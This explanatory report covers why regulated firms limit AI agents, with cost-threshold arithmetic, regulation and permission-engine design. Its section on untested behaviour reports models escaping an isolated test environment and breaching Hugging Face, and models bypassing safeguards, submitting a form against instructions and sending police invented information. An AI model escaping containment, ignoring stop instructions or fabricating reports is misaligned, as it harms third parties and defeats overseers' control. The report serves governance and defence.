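# Why regulated sectors restrict autonomous AI actions: permissions, narrow deployment and validation before production use

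## AI agents, security tools and the three kinds of limit

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, with limited human involvement. A company might use one to answer customers, match invoices to payments or repair faulty code. Banks, insurers, electricity grid operators and other regulated firms also use agents, but they limit which systems an agent can reach, restrict where and how much it may act, and test it before connecting it to production, the live systems that serve customers or run equipment.

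These limits most affect agentic security tools, which are AI agents that investigate alerts, contain attacks, fix flaws or test defences. They are most useful when they act immediately, but that speed also makes their mistakes damaging, because they can cut off a healthy system before a person has looked at the case.

Official advice on these tools differs. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, includes software patching and attack simulation among the security tasks that financial firms could give to agents, in the June draft of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). Australia's national cyber security agency (ASD's ACSC) is stricter. Its *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, says organisations should use agents only for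 low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A tool that can shut down part of a bank's network on a working day is not low-risk, so a bank that wants one has to decide for itself how to reconcile the two sets of advice.

### From an alert to an action

Suppose a bank runs an AI agent in its security operations centre, which monitors the bank's networks and responds to attacks. The agent reads alerts from monitoring software. It can also contain an attack, or stop it from spreading, by disconnecting a laptop from the network, disabling a user account, or isolating a server that processes payments. One night the monitoring software reports that a laptop in the mortgage department is rapidly encrypting files. This is a typical sign of ransomware, malicious software that locks files so that criminals can demand money for them.

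The alert is the input. The software around the model combines it with the bank's prewritten instructions and any stored notes on earlier cases, then passes everything to the model. Some of this text may come from outsiders. For example, a suspicious email reaches the model exactly as the attacker wrote it.

The model then makes a decision. It is normally a large language model, the kind of system that powers chatbots. It may first request more information, such as a list of the other programs that ran on the laptop that evening, before concluding that the laptop is infected. So far it has produced only text, and the laptop is still connected.

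The text becomes an action through a tool call. The model's output names a tool and fills in the details, in this case the tool for disconnecting devices and the number of the laptop. Ordinary software then passes the request to the program that manages the bank's laptops. Tools of this kind can write to databases, control devices or make payments, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's digital and media regulator. A model without a tool for disconnecting laptops can only recommend that step.

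The laptop-management program then requires a credential, which is a password, key or token used to prove who is asking. The program checks that the credential is genuine and that its holder may disconnect laptops, but not whether the laptop is infected. It therefore accepts a mistaken order if the credential is valid, and it also accepts an order from someone who has stolen the credential.

In the last step, the action takes effect on a live system. The laptop loses its network connection, and the model receives a report of the result as new input. The chain then starts again, perhaps with the account of whoever was logged in, and can repeat many times in one investigation.

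IMDA also counts the controls that restrict an agent and the logs that record its actions as parts of the agent. A bank therefore buys or builds a whole system that includes a model, and a change to any part can alter what the system does. The Financial Stability Board's final guidance of October 2026, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), warns that agents' capabilities can change over time, especially when they gain new tools or receive new prompts. If a bank gives its security agent a tool for resetting passwords, for example, the agent poses new risks even though its model is unchanged.

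### Chatbots and fixed automation

A chatbot can make the same mistake about the laptop as an agent, but a person has to act on the chatbot's answer before it has any effect. Generative AI, as ASD's ACSC describes it, makes text, images and other content for people to use or act on. If an analyst pastes the alert into a chatbot and gets a wrong answer, the analyst still has to believe it and act on it, and has a chance to notice the error first. An agent acts without this human check unless the bank deliberately requires one.

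Software that acts without a person is not new. Engineers have long programmed industrial equipment with ladder logic, a notation for fixed rules. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners, lists ladder logic among the older forms of automation. A security team can write a similar rule that disconnects any laptop that encrypts more than 500 files in a minute. The software running this rule has a credential and acts on live systems, as an AI agent does, but it doesn't use an AI model to decide what to do.

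An engineer can read such a rule and know in advance what it will do. But the rule does nothing about an attack that nobody foresaw, and it disconnects an employee who is encrypting a backup for a good reason. An agent can investigate the backup, find the reason and leave the laptop alone, but the bank can't predict the agent's actions as reliably. CISA explains that developers usually build some randomness into large language models, and ASD's ACSC warns that an agent may take different actions even when the prompts appear identical.

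The problem arises even with simple work. The FSB gives the example of a financial firm that pairs an agent with a large language model for some operational tasks, which follow a short, definite set of steps. An error by the language model could still lead the agent to do a task twice, do things in the wrong order or attempt something outside its assigned range.

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent, and IMDA finds that most agents inside companies are hybrids that combine fixed rules with some freedom to decide. A bank could, for instance, let the model investigate the alert and leave the disconnection to a fixed script that cannot disconnect certain machines. Buyers therefore need to find out which steps the model controls, because the word "agentic" doesn't specify them.

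### What a wrong action costs

The three containment actions of the bank's agent look alike to the model because each is a tool call with a name and a few details, but their consequences differ greatly. If the agent disconnects a healthy laptop, one employee loses a morning and a technician reconnects the machine. Disabling an account is harder to judge because some accounts belong to programs. If the agent disables the account that the overnight payment software uses to log in, that software stops. Isolating the payment server may keep an intruder away from the bank's money, but it also halts the payments of customers who have nothing to do with the attack. The bank can reconnect the server within minutes of discovering the mistake, but salaries due while it was isolated will still be late.

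In some industries the damage can be physical. Operational technology consists of computers that monitor and control equipment such as pumps, turbines and switches. In a waterworks, a sensor measures the level of a tank, a small industrial computer called a programmable logic controller starts and stops the pump that fills it, and staff watch the process through a supervisory system. Disconnecting a suspicious computer is routine on the office network, which handles email and invoices, but disconnecting the controller could leave the pump running or the staff unable to monitor the tank. CISA uses the word "safety" only for this kind of physical danger, and gives dams, wastewater treatment and traffic control as examples. It also reports that large language models typically work in the office network, perhaps on data copied from the plant, while machine learning closer to the equipment typically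 uses narrower models to make predictions, such as when a part will need maintenance.

### Who decides in a regulated firm

Several people at a bank have a say over the agent, and they want different things from it. The board and senior management set the outer limits by deciding how much risk the bank will accept. The FSB suggests that they may prohibit some uses, such as fully automated decisions in critical parts of the business.

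Many financial firms divide oversight of AI agents among three lines of defence. The first is the business itself, where each agent has a business owner, the manager whose unit uses it and who answers for the results. The second is an independent risk function, which often includes the specialists who test models. The third is internal audit, which checks that the other two have done their work. The FSB insists that the people who test and audit an AI system be separate from those who develop it, and that they have enough skill and authority to challenge the developers.

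An agentic security tool fits this scheme a little awkwardly. If the marketing department wants an agent, the bank's security chief can review it sceptically and ask what it will have access to. But the security chief is likely to be the business owner of an agent used in the security operations centre, and wants it to work, so more depends on the risk and validation team. The head of payments also has an interest, probably a different one, because they will get the complaints if the agent isolates the payment server for no good reason. The engineers who run a waterworks or a power station are in a similar position.

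A supervisor is a public authority that checks whether a bank is managing its risks and can order changes if it is not. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is not a supervisor in this sense. It describes its practices as a menu, with no legal force, although it strongly encourages boards to refer to them. National and regional authorities set the binding rules.

Suppliers hold much of the information a bank needs to decide whether to approve an AI product, though they have no say in the decision. Banks often cannot see what data a supplier used to train its model or how the supplier uses the bank's own data, yet they remain accountable for what the AI does. The FSB reports that some large banks ask suppliers for standard disclosures and read the release notes of new versions to catch AI features that nobody at the bank has approved. If a supplier will not disclose enough, the bank can run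 more tests of its own, limit the product to low-risk work or decline to use it.

None of these people can pass the responsibility to the agent. The June draft proposed that firms adapt their staff controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the final version drops this idea and tells firms to recognise that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

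### Permissions, deployment scope and validation

A firm limits what an agent can reach with a permission model, the rules and software that determine which tools, data and actions the agent can use. These limits apply at the tool call and the credential, so they work even when the agent's model has reasoned badly. A basic distinction is between read and write access, so an agent may be able to look up an account but not disable it. Both FSB and ASD's ACSC recommend least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task needs, for only as long as it needs it. Instead of allowing or refusing a request outright, the firm can also set up an approval gate, where the agent must stop until a person accepts or rejects its proposed action.

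An agent's deployment scope is the set of systems, action types, volumes and hours within which it may operate. The bank's agent might hold a credential that works on every laptop the bank owns, while the bank lets it act alone only on laptops in the branches, only at night, and on no more than ten an hour. The hourly limit matters because permissions are checked separately for each request, so an agent allowed to disconnect one laptop could go on to disconnect four thousand and close the bank. Many firms start with a small scope, widen it in steps as evidence accumulates, and narrow it after failures, a practice called graduated autonomy.

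Permissions and scope overlap in practice. Engineers often enforce a narrow scope by reducing permissions, and ASD's ACSC suggests using restricted interfaces to phase in an agent. But the two can change at different times and for different reasons. For example, a bank may widen an agent's scope after three incident-free months without issuing new credentials.

Validation is independent testing of whether a system is fit for its intended use, before and after it goes live. One method is shadow mode, in which the agent runs on live inputs and the firm records its decisions without carrying them out. Validation doesn't block any actions itself, but the business owner and the risk team use the evidence from it to decide how far to relax the other two limits, permissions and narrow deployment.

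The FSB describes a financial firm that applied all three kinds of limit to its first agents, which did simple operational work. The firm tested every task the agents were allowed to perform, and repeated the tests at different times to look for changes in performance. Staff also tried to make an agent take forbidden actions, such as trying to access financial accounts. The firm kept the agents away from those accounts, from customers and from work that carried legal or regulatory duties, and kept checking samples of their work. For the agent in the security operations centre, a comparable test would be to replay a year of old alerts, including false alarms, and count how often it would have isolated the payment server when there was no threat.

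## Why regulated firms limit what an AI agent may do

The bank can replay a year of old alerts to measure how often its agent is right, but this doesn't show how accurate the agent needs to be. An agent that is right nine times in ten may be reliable enough to disconnect laptops but far too unreliable to isolate the payment server, because a mistake with the server does much more damage. A short calculation makes the comparison exact, and most of the reasons firms and regulators give for limiting agents concern one of the quantities in that calculation.

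### When acting alone pays

Take a single alert that is true with probability q. The agent can act at once, or it can leave the decision to an analyst who will reach it later. If the attack is real, acting at once saves D, the damage the attacker would do before the analyst steps in. If the alert is false, acting costs L, the loss from cutting off a healthy system. On average, acting alone saves qD and costs (1 − q)L, so it pays when

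qD > (1 − q)L, which is the same as q > L / (L + D).

Suppose needlessly disconnecting a laptop costs $500 in lost work and technician time, while promptly disconnecting an infected one saves $50,000 in files and repairs. The threshold is 500 / 50,500, or about 1%, so the agent should disconnect the laptop even if only two such alerts in a hundred are real. For the payment server, suppose a needless shutdown costs $5 million and immediately stopping a real intruder saves $2 million. The threshold is 5 / 7, or about 71%, and below that the agent should leave the server to the analyst.

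The probability q depends on how common attacks are as well as on how accurate the monitoring software is. If one machine in a thousand is under attack, a network of 100,000 machines has 100 under attack. Software that catches 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy machines would correctly flag 99 of those, but it would also flag 999 healthy machines. Only 99 of the 1,098 alerts would be real, so q would be about 9%. That is high enough to justify disconnecting a laptop but far too low to justify isolating the server. An agent that investigates before it acts can raise q, which is much of its appeal over a fixed rule.

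The rule assumes that the analyst's later decision would be correct. If analysts make mistakes too, waiting is worth less. Suppose the analyst would wrongly isolate a healthy server in one false alert out of five. Waiting then avoids only $4 million of the $5 million loss. Suppose the analyst would also miss one real attack in ten, and each miss costs a further $20 million. Acting at once on a real attack then saves an average of $4 million instead of $2 million, and the threshold falls from 71% to 50%. If an analyst on the night shift makes no mistakes and answers within two minutes, so that D shrinks to $200,000, the threshold for the server rises to 96%.

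The rule also simplifies by treating each alert separately. If a routine software update makes thousands of laptops look infected on the same morning, the agent may disconnect them all, and the cost is then far more than $500 each because nobody is left to do the work.

### Irreversible harm

The FSB warns that people may find it difficult or impossible to override or repair what an agent has done. For example, if an agent pays a stranger's account, the bank can ask for the money back but often cannot take it. In the threshold rule, L must include irreversible harm, including lasting consequences such as late salaries, even when the action itself is easy to reverse.

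However, waiting can cause irreversible harm too. If ransomware encrypts files that have no backup, they may be lost for good, and every minute an infected laptop stays connected puts more of them at risk. Irreversibility is a strong argument against letting an agent send money by itself, but it favors letting an agent disconnect the laptop, because a technician can easily reconnect it.

The rule also relies on averages, which suit a firm that can absorb an occasional loss, but not a loss that would put it out of business or kill someone. An engineer at a waterworks who fears that a wrong command could injure a colleague will not weigh that risk against a hundred mornings of avoided downtime. The sensible course is to forbid the command, however sure the agent is, and deal with the attack another way.

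A new version of an agent's model may perform worse than the old one, and the FSB cautions that returning to the old version can be difficult or impossible for some kinds of AI. A bank that rents its model from a supplier may find that the supplier no longer offers the version the bank tested.

### Services that others depend on

A payment server matters because many other things stop when it does. Agents add to this problem because they work by connecting to databases, other software and other agents. The FSB points out that a malfunctioning agent can disrupt all of them. ASD's ACSC describes a hypothetical scenario in which several agents share a job. A small fault in their coordination makes them replan repeatedly and hand each other vague tasks, until the extra traffic strains the systems they run on. Some agents then produce false results, which others accept as true.

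The scenario is hypothetical, but one error in security software has already disrupted many organisations at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and interrupted work at banks, airlines and hospitals. No AI agent was involved. The update spread quickly because thousands of organisations had given the same product deep access to their machines, and a popular agentic security tool would have similar access. The FSB also worries that if many financial firms rely on the same models, they may all react in the same way at once and make a market crisis worse.

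Much of this damage falls on people outside the firm. If the bank counts only its own $5 million loss from isolating the payment server, it will isolate the server more readily than others would want. If the stoppage costs customers and other banks another $5 million, counting their losses raises the threshold from 71% to 83%. Outside losses like these are a standard case for regulation, because the firm has no financial reason to count losses it does not pay. But an intruder who gets through one bank may also attack its customers and partners, so D can grow too, and limits based only on the cost of a wrong shutdown will be too tight.

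### Legal responsibility

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a binding EU law, has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. It makes a firm's management body ultimately responsible for technology risk, and it keeps the firm fully responsible for its legal duties when an outside supplier runs the technology. Firms must also tell their supervisor about major technology incidents, including unplanned failures as well as attacks. The first notice is due within a day of discovery. If the security agent isolated the payment server by mistake for long enough, the bank would probably have to report the outage.

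A bank is responsible for what both its employees and its AI agents do, but it may limit an agent more tightly because it cannot vet or discipline it in the same way. It can interview an analyst, train them for months, ask why they isolated a server, and dismiss them if the answer is bad. An analyst who fears dismissal has a personal reason to hesitate before taking a drastic step, whereas an agent has no job to lose. ASD's ACSC observes that governance rules designed for people do not always carry over to agents.

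The firm is just as responsible for an attack that it failed to stop, so in principle legal responsibility should make a bank weigh L and D without favouring either. In practice, people assign blame differently for the two errors. When an agent shuts down payments for no reason, everyone knows which tool did it and who approved the tool. When an attack spreads for an hour because no tool was allowed to act, people first blame the attacker. Managers who have to defend their decisions may therefore prefer the error of failing to stop an attack, even when it does more harm.

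The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires firms that use them to follow the maker's instructions, assign oversight to competent, trained people, monitor the systems and keep their logs for at least six months. Financial firms meet the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in financial law.

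Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act do not yet apply to high-risk systems. The EU postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The list includes pricing life and health insurance and judging whether a person is creditworthy, so an agent that refuses loans will fall under both articles. It also includes AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The explanatory text at the front of the Act exempts components used only for cybersecurity, so the articles usually will not cover an agent that only defends a network.

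### The duty to explain

Firms must be able to give reasons for some decisions. When a US lender turns down a credit application, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, generally give the lender 30 days to notify the applicant. The applicant has a right to the specific principal reasons. Stating that the applicant fell short of the required score or did not meet the lender's internal standards is not enough.

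A lender therefore breaches the rule if its agent refuses loans for reasons nobody can reconstruct, even if every refusal is sound. Unlike the other reasons for limits, the duty to explain does not enter the threshold calculation, because it applies to correct decisions as much as to wrong ones. A language model will readily give a reason when asked, but a plausible reason written afterwards may not be what produced the decision.

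The argument is much weaker for security tools, because nobody has a legal right to a letter explaining why their work laptop was disconnected. The bank may still need an explanation for its own purposes, and DORA requires a report on the root cause after a major incident. A good log of what the agent read, requested and did will provide much of the information needed for both, and is often at least as useful as an analyst's own notes.

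A lack of explanation does harm the case for a security agent, but less directly. According to the FSB, when nobody can follow a model's reasoning, it is harder to tell a cause from a coincidence, notice errors and test the system independently. Suppose the agent was right about 95% of the old alerts in a replay. It could have got that score by recognising the attackers' methods, which may work again next year, or by treating weekend activity as suspicious because most of last year's attacks happened then, which may not work again.

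### Behaviour that tests do not reveal

The bank gets the value of q for the threshold rule from tests, and agents cause the most difficulty at this stage. The FSB warns that some of an agent's mistakes may appear only after it goes live, and that an agent can take hundreds of steps towards a goal, with a chance of error at each one. If an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will complete 200 steps without a mistake only about 82% of the time. Many of the mistakes will be harmless, and an agent can notice and correct some of them, but testing steps one by one will still make the agent look safer than it is.

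ASD's ACSC notes that agents based on large language models may behave differently when they are being evaluated, and may bypass the instructions meant to govern them in order to reach a goal. If an agent does behave differently in tests, a clean test record is less informative than it appears, and more testing of the same kind won't help much.

Two disclosures in 2026 gave banks actual cases to consider. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced a security incident during an evaluation of some of its most advanced models, which it had placed in what it described as a highly isolated environment. According to Henrys, in *Advanced AI models went rogue and hacked startup in 'unprecedented incident'*, an agent escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had announced the break-in a week earlier, saying that an autonomous agent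 had carried it out from start to finish, but it did not yet know whose agent it was. By the end of the month CrowdStrike was helping OpenAI check its account of what the models had done, and the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research were working on an outside assessment of the models' behaviour.

Crosman (2026), in *OpenAI models' Hugging Face breach is a red flag for bankers*, acknowledges that the incident did not affect the financial industry directly but presents it as a warning to banks that are deploying agents. A bank that keeps an agent away from customer accounts relies on the same sort of barrier that failed at OpenAI, and few banks understand these models better than OpenAI does. Hugging Face was breached even though it had no part in the test, and a bank could as easily have been the victim.

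The July incident is limited evidence about the agents that banks buy. OpenAI was deliberately testing what its most advanced models could do, and a single escape cannot show how often a commercial product would do something similar. Still, the problem may extend beyond a few unreleased models. Henrys quotes Matt Suiche, an engineer at the security company Tolmo, who said his firm's agents already achieved comparable results without the latest models.

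On 9 October, Anthropic reported cases in which its Claude models bypassed safeguards and took unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to government agencies, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. In one run, a model submitted an online form despite instructions to stop before submitting it. In another, a model sent the police a tip containing invented information, and the site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal and knew of no case that involved customer data. It still restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it could establish that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable.

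Anthropic also tested new tools for detecting and blocking such behaviour, and they stopped every reported case. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about these cases, and the difficult ones are those nobody has thought of. The company concluded that training a model to behave well may not be enough, and that restricted access and continuous monitoring are also necessary.

A bank may learn more from the form incident than from the break-in at Hugging Face, because the form incident required no great hacking skill. The model was plainly told to stop at a certain point and went past it. A bank might likewise instruct its agent never to isolate a payment server without asking, but if the agent's credential allows it to isolate the server, that instruction is the only safeguard.

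### Banks shut out their customers' agents

On 13 October Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, told analysts that the bank would not let just any outside agent into its systems. "You don't want rogue agents, and it could be thousands of them," he said, as quoted in Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. He was concerned about personal assistants such as Meta's Muse, not the many agents that JPMorgan itself uses. Muse, which came out in September, can fill in forms and make purchases for its user. Some customers give such an assistant their banking username and password, and it logs in as them.

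The Paypers (2026) reports that Citi also does not let outside agents log in to customer accounts or make transactions there, and that Bank of America is limiting their access to consumer deposits. On 22 October the news site Axios reported that banks had detected agents inside customer accounts, and Reuters confirmed that major banks were blocking them. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* reports that Morgan Stanley and the brokerage Charles Schwab also block outside agents.

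Most of these firms still let outside software look at accounts. According to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026), JPMorgan customers can let an agent read a balance through an approved connector such as Plaid, which links bank accounts to other companies' apps, but the agent cannot send money or pay bills. Schwab is building its own connection, which would allow research and balance checks but not transfers. It uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI to other software. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* explains that the protocol does not by itself make a connection read-only. Schwab would have to impose that limit through the permissions it grants.

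The banks say they are protecting customers, and the claim has some merit. When an agent logs in with a customer's password, the bank may be unable to tell whether it is dealing with the agent or the customer, or whether the customer actually made a request or the agent came up with it. Axios reported that some agents had attempted actions beyond their users' instructions, and that some had contacted bank call centres.

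However, there is little evidence of actual harm. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* says the reports describe a risk and do not prove widespread unauthorised transfers, and Gulf News found no confirmed report of a customer losing money. Morgan Stanley said it had not observed any rogue agents on its platforms. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the number of blocked attempts by major agents was in the "tens and twenties" each week. That is a small number for a large brokerage, although Muse had been available for less than two months.

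Liability is a firmer reason to limit agents. The US rule Regulation E generally requires a bank to refund a consumer for an unauthorised electronic transfer, except for a limited share of the loss that the consumer bears. But if the consumer gave the login to another person, that person's transfers do not count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. The rule was written with people in mind, so it is not obvious how it treats an AI agent. It is also unclear whether a bank must refund a customer who shared a password so that an assistant could draw up a budget, if the assistant then used it to pay for a holiday.

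The banks are trying to settle who is liable, in their own favour, before a court does. JPMorgan has said that customers who authorise outside agents should understand the risks, including that they may become liable themselves. According to Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools*, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo are changing the terms of their digital services to make liability explicit. Bank of America says its restriction will stay while it works out who is liable for a payment that an AI authorises. The Paypers reports that officials also believe the law may need clarifying, and regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions.

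A less flattering explanation is that banks want to keep cheap deposits. Many customers leave money in accounts that pay almost nothing, and the banks lend it out at a profit. The chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, warned that AI assistants could automatically move household cash into accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5%, while the average US checking account pays 0.1%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. According to The Paypers' account of the warning, paying 3% on that money would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings.

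The $47 billion is best read as an upper limit. It assumes that the banks would have to pay 3% on every dollar, but some of the money is needed for next week's rent or payroll and would stay where it is. Customers can also move their savings themselves, and most have not made the effort. An agent would remove that effort, which is what worries the banks. Their executives have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits to products with better returns, so the banks' motive is more than suspicion of outsiders.

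JPMorgan's own plans fit either explanation. It has begun piloting Smart Cash, a tool that forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves money to earn a higher return, so the bank evidently does not consider automated transfers too dangerous in themselves. It may trust Smart Cash because it built and tested the tool and can switch it off. It may also prefer to decide for itself which customers get a better rate and where their money goes.

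In terms of the threshold rule, a bank gains very little from an outside agent. The customer gets most of the benefit when the agent acts well, the bank may have to pay when it acts badly, and the bank loses deposits when the agent successfully moves money to a rival's savings account. Safety, liability and deposits are all reasons to block transfers for now, so we cannot infer from the block which matters most. The banks' behaviour once the law on liability is clear will be better evidence. If they then let agents pay bills but still refuse transfers to savings accounts elsewhere, safety will be a poor explanation for the refusal.

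### Official guidance and its legal force

No law required the banks to block outside agents, and most of what authorities have published about agents is advice. This includes the FSB's practices, and firms that follow them must still comply with local law. The draft of 10 June 2026 broadly favours adoption. It recommends stricter controls where a firm is large or the use is critical, and lighter ones elsewhere. It also lists weaker defences against fraud as a possible drawback of not using AI.

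The industry raised few objections to that approach. In its reply of 21 July, GFMA (2026), which represents financial firms worldwide, welcomed the FSB's effort to promote a consistent international approach and emphasised the potential benefits of agents.

The final report came out on 15 October, two days after Dimon's remarks, and is firmer about agents than the draft. The FSB said it had strengthened this part because of responses to the draft, growing interest among financial firms and the distinct risks of agents, according to CNA. CNA also lists the Hugging Face incident among the events that had alarmed policymakers. The report calls for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses and clear triggers that make an agent seek approval. In a passage quoted by PYMNTS, it also tells firms to recognise the risks of not adopting AI, including a "diminished capacity to detect and manage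 cyber threats".

The May 2026 guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance is more cautious. The agencies wrote for governments, critical infrastructure operators and industry, and they cannot require a bank to follow their advice. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to consider simpler alternatives, such as abolishing a repetitive task that has little value. One reason they give for concern is that security tools and standards for agents are immature, so their position could soften as these improve.

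Advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks limits L but ignores D, the cost of waiting. This hardly matters for most office work, since an invoice can wait until morning, but it matters a good deal for security tools, where waiting is often the more expensive choice. The FSB warns that advanced models are shortening the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in an attack. If faster attackers raised the payment server's D from $2 million to $10 million, the threshold would drop from 71% to 33%, even though the agent's mistakes would be just as dangerous.

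The main document for operational technology is the guidance that CISA and its partners released on 3 December 2025, which is also advisory. NSA (2025), which announced the guidance as a co-author, says operators should integrate AI only when it has clear benefits that outweigh the risks. This leaves the burden of proof with whoever wants to install the AI. That seems right for equipment that can injure people, and the engineers who run it would probably have insisted on this anyway.

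FINRA, a private body that oversees US securities brokers under federal law, published its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* in December 2025. The report warns that AI agents may act without human approval or go beyond what the user intended, and that their many steps of reasoning can make their actions hard to audit. It creates no new obligations, but FINRA's existing rules, such as the duty to supervise a firm's business, bind its members regardless of the technology they use.

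Ignoring this advice can still have consequences for a firm. Mondaq's *The FSB’s Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) expects the FSB's practices to influence supervisors, and finds that they match ideas already in the AI Act and DORA. A supervisor cannot fine a bank for departing from the FSB's practices, but it can ask the bank to explain how it controls its agents. The bank will need to justify those controls if a security agent has just stopped salary payments to a large number of people.

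## How permissions decide what an agent can reach

A permission model can stop a security agent from isolating the payment server where a written instruction might not, because software outside the AI model allows or blocks each tool call.

Least privilege is much older than AI agents, and experts broadly agree that it should apply to them. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), a group of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, open their list of ten principles for managing agents' risks with least privilege and a traceable identity. In practice, however, an agent typically has the same access to every tool, including those its current task doesn't need, according to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025).

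### One tool call, step by step

Take the laptop in the mortgage department again. The agent has concluded that ransomware is encrypting its files and proposes to disconnect it.

The agent needs its own identity. If it logged in with an analyst's account, nobody could tell from the records which of the two had acted, and disabling the agent would lock out the analyst. ASD's ACSC advises developers to give each agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates. It also recommends keeping a registry of agents and refusing access to any agent or key not listed in it.

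The agent's request goes to a policy engine, a program that holds the bank's rules. The request includes the agent, the tool, the action, the target and the case that the security team opened for the alert. The engine needs all five because a request can be right in every respect but one. For example, the agent may be allowed to look up a laptop with the laptop-management tool but not to disconnect it. The case gives the reason for the action, so a request to disconnect a laptop with no open case is suspect even if it comes from the right agent.

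If the rules allow the action, the engine issues a credential for it. An ordinary password or key may work for months, and anyone who steals it can use it for just as long. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that instead issues a signed token for a particular agent, action, target and purpose. Its sample token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once. A second program, the gateway, checks the token again before passing the call to the tool. It confirms that the signature is genuine, that the token is still valid and has a use left, and that the agent presenting it is the one it names.

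The system should record the call before the tool runs, and the outcome afterwards. If the laptop-management program crashes halfway through, a log that covers only finished actions will contain no trace of the attempt, and the laptop may or may not be offline. If the call was logged first, staff can see that it started and never finished, so they know which machine to check. ASD's ACSC also recommends that agents have no write access to logs, since a hijacked agent could otherwise erase the evidence.

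Finally, the model receives the result. If the engine refused the call, the model also receives the reason, so the agent can try something it is allowed to do, such as asking an analyst to disconnect the laptop.

These checks take very little time. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao measured a median of less than 0.2 milliseconds for each step. Kodathala (2026) tested a similar gateway in *aiAuthZ*, which added at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision, while the AI models took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds to respond. A bank's network would add some delay, but even a check a hundred times slower would hardly matter to an agent trying to stop ransomware. Unlike waiting for an analyst, automatic permission checks therefore preserve most of a security agent's speed.

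### Roles, attributes and single tasks

Firms write permission rules in several ways and often combine them. Role-based access attaches permissions to a job, so every security analyst might be able to disconnect laptops, disable accounts and isolate servers. This makes it easy to add a new analyst, who needs one entry in the system instead of fifty. But an agent with the same role can reach the payment server even when its task involves only one laptop.

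Attribute-based access depends on facts at the time of the request. The bank could let the agent disconnect a machine only if it is a laptop, has raised an alert in the past ten minutes and does not belong to the payroll team. The FSB's June draft recommends this kind of access management for agents, with permissions that change in real time according to factors such as behaviour, location and device security. However, the rules work properly only if the facts are accurate. If the bank's inventory wrongly lists a payment server as a spare laptop, the agent can disconnect it.

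Per-task permissions give an agent no standing access. In a sample money-transfer rule from Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, the agent must already hold permission to read the account balance before it can send money. It must also state that it is paying a bill or sending a payment, and a trusted source must support the recipient's details. Their rules can also stop an agent from holding two dangerous permissions in the same session, such as access to sensitive data and a way to send messages outside the company.

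The stated purpose is a weak protection because the model supplies it. A hijacked agent can label a transfer as a bill payment. Checking the recipient offers stronger protection because the model cannot make an account number trustworthy by describing it differently.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* points out that agents often have no developer to set an access policy, only a user who types in a task and may know little about security. A bank has specialists who write these policies, but they can mistakenly allow too much access or too little. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao built a program that looks for such mistakes before an agent goes live. In a customer-service policy with eight permissions, it found that no agent could ever obtain permission to delete a customer, because two of the rules contradicted each other. A person could check the 28 pairs that eight permissions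 form by hand, but 200 permissions would form 19,900 pairs.

### Why a check at start-up is not enough

Some systems check an agent's permissions only when it starts. This is simple, but permissions can change while the agent is running. If a bank withdraws an agent's access to servers at noon because of a suspected break-in, an agent that started at eight may keep isolating servers all afternoon.

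In a hypothetical example from ASD's ACSC, an organisation adds another company's scheduling component to a customer-support agent and grants the component broad access at start-up. An attacker later takes over the component. The agent still relies on the stored approvals, so the attacker can use sensitive account functions. The attacker then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend checking identity and permission on each request, at a central point. But if that point fails, the agent must either stop or act unchecked. A bank should decide in advance which it prefers, since an attacker may well try to cause the failure.

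Repeated checks also allow a system to reduce an agent's access when the agent behaves strangely. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao give each agent a trust score between 0 and 1, starting at 0.8. Each refused request or other anomaly multiplies the score by 0.7, so three in a row lower the initial score to 0.56, then 0.392, then 0.274. By default, the agent can no longer change anything after the second anomaly and is isolated after the third. Trust returns slowly because each normal action closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1. Their sample rule for sending money requires a score of at least 0.8, so after a single anomaly the agent would need 79 normal actions before it could send money again.

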